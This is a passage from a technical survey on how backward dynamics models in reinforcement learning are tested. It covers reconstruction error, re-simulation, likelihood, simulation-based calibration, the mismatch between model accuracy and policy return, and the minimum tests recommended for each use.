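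Even a small error rate can matter when success is rare. Suppose 20 per cent of attempts succeed, and the judge labels all of them as successes but also gives that label to 5 per cent of failures. Out of 100 attempts, it will label 24 as successes, and 4 of those labels, or one in six, will be wrong. If only 2 per cent of attempts succeed, the same error rates make about 5 of every 7 success labels wrong.

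Some methods for language models infer what would have happened without rerunning the task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes C3, which replaces one turn of an attempt with a default response and has a language model estimate how the rest would have gone. The turn's credit is the difference between the real and estimated results. According to the survey, using a different default or a different model changes the quantity being estimated. Two such systems could therefore give the same recorded turn different credit even if neither miscalculated, and only rerunning the task with the replacement would show which estimate was closer.

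## How backward models are tested

Researchers test a backward model on recorded transitions, where they know what came before, or by simulating forward from the pasts it generates. They can't test the past by experiment, the way they can rerun a task with a different action to see where it leads. The table lists the usual tests, roughly from the weakest to the strongest evidence about the past. The exception is the last row, a policy's return, which measures how useful the model is.

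| Test | Could it have happened? | How probable is it? | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step error on held-out data | Not reliably | No | Only where one past fits |
| Multi-step error against recorded trajectories | Not reliably | No | Only where one past fits |
| Round trip through a learned forward model | Yes, if the forward model is right | No | No |
| Re-execution in a simulator | Yes, for each step | No | No |
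| Likelihood and calibration | Partly | Yes, for the policy that gathered the data | No |
| Return of the trained policy | No | No | No |

### Error against the recorded past

In the simplest test, researchers hold back some recorded transitions from training, give the model the next state and the action, and measure how far its prediction is from the recorded previous state. Lai and colleagues tested both their forward and backward models this way and concluded that how hard each direction is to learn depends on the task.

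*Two Actions from One State* (2026) proves a limit on when a network can recover previous states from the next state and the action. If it recovers two previous states, each with an error below $\epsilon$, and they are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, the same action cannot have led from both to the same next state. In the pillar example, the predecessors at −1 and +1 do lead to the same state, so any single prediction must miss at least one of them by 1 or more. A high one-step error can therefore mean that the model is poor or that several pasts fit. It can also mean that the data are unusual. To detect unfamiliar conditions, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a forward and a backward model on clean trajectories, then compares how well each fits a new transition.

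A low one-step error can also mislead if the state changes little in each step. When a robot moves 1 centimetre per step, a model that always returns the present state is off by only 1 centimetre. Any one-step test should include this no-change prediction as a baseline.

The multi-step test feeds the model's predictions back to it and compares each one with the recorded state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a careful example for forward models. It used 100 recorded sequences of eight states for each of five trained models and gave the average error and its spread at every step. Lambert and colleagues' study of compounding errors also rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1, so that metres and radians counted equally. It plotted the 95th percentile as well as the median, because a median alone would hide the few rollouts that go badly wrong. BMPO's measure averages the forward and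 backward halves of a trajectory, so it doesn't show how accurate the backward half is.

Distance to the recorded past has a more basic flaw, because it can favour a wrong model over a correct one. In the pillar example, a correct model samples −1 or +1 with equal probability. Half its samples match the recorded past and the other half are 2 units away, so its average squared error is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. A model that always predicts 0, a position inside the pillar, has an average squared error of 1. In general, sampling from the correct distribution gives twice the average squared error of always predicting its mean.

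In the cosmology study *TILING I*, Triantafyllou, Mesinger and colleagues (2026) inferred how matter was distributed in the early universe from simulated maps of a later period. Their system first makes a single best guess at these starting conditions, then uses a diffusion model to generate a range of possible ones. The best guess alone correlated better with the true starting conditions, but its other statistics, such as how strongly matter clumps at each scale, were clearly wrong.

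*BiTrajDiff*, by contrast, measures how far each generated trajectory is from the nearest one in the dataset and counts a larger distance as greater diversity. It also measures next-state error to avoid counting impossible trajectories as diverse. Neither measure shows whether the model generates different pasts in the right proportions.

The energy score, which weather forecasters use, removes the bias towards averages. It is the average distance from the samples to the recorded state minus half the average distance between pairs of samples, and lower scores are better. In the pillar example, the correct model scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the averaging model scores 1 − 0 = 1.

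### Simulating forward from an imagined past

The round-trip test uses a learned forward model to check whether an imagined predecessor leads to the observed state. CABI uses it as a filter. The test requires no record of the true past, so it also works in the middle of a rollout.

The test does not check whether the model gives each past the right probability. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of arrivals in $s'$ come from $s_1$ and 10 per cent from $s_2$. A model that returns each state half the time passes every time, and so does one that always returns $s_2$, because both states lead to $s'$.

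Log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded past, exposes the error. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss per prediction is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

Over 20 recorded transitions, this adds up to about 7.4 nats, so the correct model typically makes the record about 1,600 times as probable as the 50/50 model does.

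The round-trip test also depends on the forward model. If both models predict that nothing changes, the round trip ends exactly where it started, however long the rollout. Re-execution is a stronger test because it replaces the learned forward model with a simulator.

This requires a simulator that can start from any state, and a complete imagined state. A picture of a robot arm, for example, doesn't show its velocity. If actions have random results, the experimenter has to run the simulator many times and check whether the observed state is among the results. When an action leads to the observed state only one time in ten, a correct predecessor will fail a single run 90% of the time.

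It also matters whether the simulator checks each step or runs the whole rollout from its earliest state, though both checks can miss an error. In the friction example without noise, the velocity halves at every step. If the imagined starting velocity is wrong by 10, the error after ten forward steps is about 0.01, and the rollout appears correct. Checking each step separately would not expose the error either, because every step could be possible. When a system loses information about its past, a wrong starting state can therefore have a low re-simulation error, as in the Burgers' equation test, where an average profile had the lowest.

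Triantafyllou and colleagues re-simulated ten of their inferred starting conditions and compared the results with the true later universe. Both the individual samples and their average matched the large structures well. The average looked too smooth because the samples disagreed about small structures, and this disagreement shows which details the data do not determine. They also changed several simulator settings from those used in training, which makes the match more convincing.

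### Likelihood

Held-out log-likelihood directly tests the probabilities a backward model assigns to possible pasts, but there is no fixed passing score. Even a perfect model gets a low score when many pasts could have led to the same state, and for continuous states the score depends on the units. Likelihood is therefore most useful for comparing models on the same data. Mixture models and normalizing flows can give the exact likelihood, while a variational autoencoder normally gives only a lower bound.

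Likelihood also penalises impossible pasts only slightly. A model that returns an impossible past 5 per cent of the time but is otherwise correct loses only about 0.05 nats per prediction. Re-execution would reject those samples. A model that generates training data needs to pass both tests.

### Simulation-based calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced a way to check this for algorithms that infer hidden quantities from data. For a backward model, the procedure is:

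1. Draw an earlier state and an action from the distribution that the model is meant to describe.
2. Simulate forward to get the later state.
3. Give the backward model the later state and the action, and draw 99 possible earlier states from it.
4. Choose one quantity, such as velocity, and count how many of the 99 samples are lower than the true value. This count is the rank of the true past, from 0 to 99.
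5. Repeat many times and check that all the ranks occur about equally often.

If the model is correct, the true past is one more draw from the same distribution as the 99 samples, so it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. When the ranks are uneven, the pattern helps identify the error. If the model is too confident, the true value often falls outside the range of the samples, so the lowest and highest ranks are too common. If the samples are too spread out, middle ranks are too common. If the samples are generally too low, high ranks are too common.

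Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 repetitions for each bar of the histogram. In ordinary statistics this takes a lot of computation, because every repetition requires a new analysis, but a trained backward model produces its samples almost instantly. For single steps, the test doesn't need a simulator, since every held-out transition already contains a past and the state it led to. The test then shows whether the model is calibrated for the policy that gathered those data. Testing it for another policy would require new data from that policy. The same procedure works for whole rollouts if researchers rank the state several steps back.

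*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) extends the original method to quantities with only a few possible values by breaking ties at random. The test then detects the 50/50 model. If we number the two predecessors 1 and 2, about 90 per cent of the ranks fall in the lower half instead of 50 per cent.

A model can also pass the test while ignoring the present completely. In the friction example with noise, suppose a model draws every earlier velocity from the overall distribution of velocities, whatever the later velocity was. The true earlier velocity ranks too high when the later velocity is high and too low when it is low, but these errors cancel over all cases and the histogram is flat.

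Modrák and colleagues fix this by also ranking a quantity that depends on both past and present. They recommend the forward likelihood, the probability of the observed present given each past. A true past usually makes the present more probable than a randomly drawn one does, so if the model ignores the present, the true past ranks too high. In their experiments, this test revealed a program that ignored all its data after only a few simulations, and one that ignored one of three data points after about 20. When the program ignored one of 20 data points, ranking the likelihood of the full dataset barely revealed the error even after 1,000 simulations.

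The same check caught programs that got each variable right but the relationship between the variables wrong. Backward models that predict every variable separately, such as the one that could put a disc on two pillars, have this weakness. The forward likelihood can come from a learned model, because Modrák and colleagues prove that a correct answer passes whichever quantity is ranked. An inaccurate forward model would make the test less sensitive but would not cause a correct backward model to fail.

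With many variables, checking them one at a time becomes impractical. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (2023) instead picks a random reference point and counts how many samples are closer to it than the true value is. In a simple example, this detected a bias that a standard coverage test missed. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) warns that in practice the number of simulations, samples and reference points limits what such tests can detect.

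Triantafyllou and colleagues applied both kinds of calibration test to their inferred starting conditions, each with 8 million values. To make this feasible, they treated the values as repeated measurements of a single variable and used 100 test cases in ten bins. The results were consistent with good calibration, but tests with so few cases can detect only large errors. Each bin should contain about 10 cases, with a standard deviation of 3, so any count from 4 to 16 would be within two standard deviations.

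Other researchers have used calibration tests on related problems:

- *OneFlowSBI* (2026) infers the hidden parameters of simulations. Its model was clearly overconfident on one task, in which it also had to learn to generate 92 coordinates of irrelevant noise. A backward model that predicts a robot's complete earlier state may have similar trouble with variables that hardly matter.
- *Compositional simulation-based inference for time series* (2024) applied simulation-based calibration to models of predators and prey and of epidemics. These systems change over time, but the task was to infer fixed parameters rather than earlier states.
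- *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is about the calibration of learned dynamics, but only in the forward direction.

Researchers do not seem to have applied simulation-based calibration to a backward model in reinforcement learning. Doing so would take little extra work for a model like BMPO's, which already outputs a distribution over previous states.

### Why accuracy and return can disagree

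Most papers on backward models test them by the return of the trained policy. Return is the right measure of whether a method helps the agent, but it is only loosely related to the model's accuracy.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether forward models that predict better also help an agent earn more reward. Models are trained to maximize the likelihood of their one-step predictions, while the agent's goal is high reward. The paper calls this difference objective mismatch. For 1,000 models of CartPole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, the researchers compared each model's likelihood with the reward an agent earned by planning with it. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when likelihood was measured on data from expert runs, but they found no clear trend on data covering the full range of states.

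Researchers also deliberately searched for a model that was accurate but poor for planning. They started from a CartPole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, and adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood the model assigned to the data. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The change barely affected the average prediction but altered the planner's choice at a critical moment.

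A standard guarantee, which Luo and colleagues call the simulation lemma, shows how much room there is for such cases. If the reward model is exact, a policy's value in the learned model differs from its true value by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the transition probabilities, added up over all next states. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of only 0.01, the bound is 49.5, about half of the highest possible return of 100. A small error therefore guarantees little, and a larger one may do no harm if it affects only states the agent never uses.

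Later work has not settled the matter. *Mismatched No More* (2021) trains the model and the policy on the same objective, a lower bound on the return. The review *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the relationship between model learning and policy "highly nuanced". *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) still found that the related methods it discussed did not directly address the underlying problem.

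All of this evidence comes from forward models, but the argument applies to backward ones too. Chelu and colleagues propose training a backward model on the value updates it produces, which is one way to reduce the mismatch. Because a model's accuracy is only loosely related to the return, a high return cannot show that an imagined past is correct. Deep RLSP learned to run and jump, but a simpler method that ignored the past scored higher on running.

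### Runs and tasks

Returns also vary with the random seed, which determines the initial network weights and other random choices in training. *BiTrajDiff* used five seeds per setting. On one Hopper dataset, the algorithm TD3BC scored 85.0 with *BiTrajDiff*'s data and 72.1 with backward data alone, with standard deviations of 10.3 and 18.9. The gap of 12.9 is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. On another Hopper dataset, IQL scored 81.1 and 62.0, with standard deviations of 5.0 and 2.4, a gap of nearly eight times its standard error.

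Papers also differ in how they show the spread of results. Lai and colleagues plot the standard error over six runs, so a standard deviation of 10 would appear as a band of about 4 on either side. Their curves would therefore look steadier than *BiTrajDiff*'s figures even if the underlying variation were the same.

ROMI's results in mazes contrasted with its results on walking and running tasks, which shows that the choice of tasks can matter as much as the number of runs. The choice of comparison methods matters too. Lai and colleagues left out Goyal and colleagues' method, partly because it had improved little on SAC, so their results don't show which use of a backward model works better.

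### What the main methods reported

The table shows which of these checks accompanied seven of the methods described so far:

| Source | Backward error | Length of backward rollouts | Proportions of possible pasts | Comparison without the backward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Indirect: an untrained model did worse | 10 to 50 steps in walking tasks | Not tested | Yes |
| Lai and colleagues (BMPO) | One-step error; multi-step error only combined with the forward model | 1 to 15 steps | Not tested | Yes |
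| Wang and colleagues (ROMI) | Measured, and comparable to the forward model's | Short | Not tested, though they compared two backward policies | Yes |
| Lindner and colleagues (Deep RLSP) | Indirect: a simulator corrected imagined steps | Up to 10 steps | Not tested | Yes |
| Lyu and colleagues (CABI) | Plots of impossible states in RiskWorld | 3 steps in RiskWorld | Not tested | Yes |
| Aminmansour and colleagues | Deliberately added in BorderWorld | Mostly 1 or 2 steps in grid worlds | Not tested | Yes |
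| *BiTrajDiff* | Next-state error | Whole segments at once | Variety measured, but not proportions | Yes |

All seven compared results with and without the backward model, but none tested whether the model assigned the right probabilities to different possible pasts. This omission matters little for value updates when moves never fail, but it is serious for Deep RLSP's conclusions about a person's goals.

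### A minimum set of tests for each use

- For spreading value estimates, rerun a sample of imagined transitions in a simulator and check the predicted rewards. If actions have random results, also check that each result appears in the right proportion. Compare the agent's return with replay and with forward planning, using the same number of updates.
- For making training data, rerun the imagined steps and report the share of impossible ones at each distance from the end state. Then train the same algorithm with forward data, with backward data and with no imagined data, on tasks with and without obstacles. Imitation also needs a check on how good the imagined actions are.
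- For labelling recordings, measure accuracy on held-out recordings with known actions, and report rare actions separately. If a robot will execute the labels, replay some of them on it.
- For inferring goals, test the calibration of whole simulated pasts, including the forward likelihood. Use cases in which the person's goals are known, vary the assumed starting state and number of steps, and include a method that ignores the past.
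- For judging actions by their outcomes, compare the model's probabilities with recorded frequencies. When it gives a 70 per cent probability that the robot turned left, the robot should have turned left about 70 per cent of the time. If the outcomes are simulated, check some against real ones, and rerun a few decisions with a different action.
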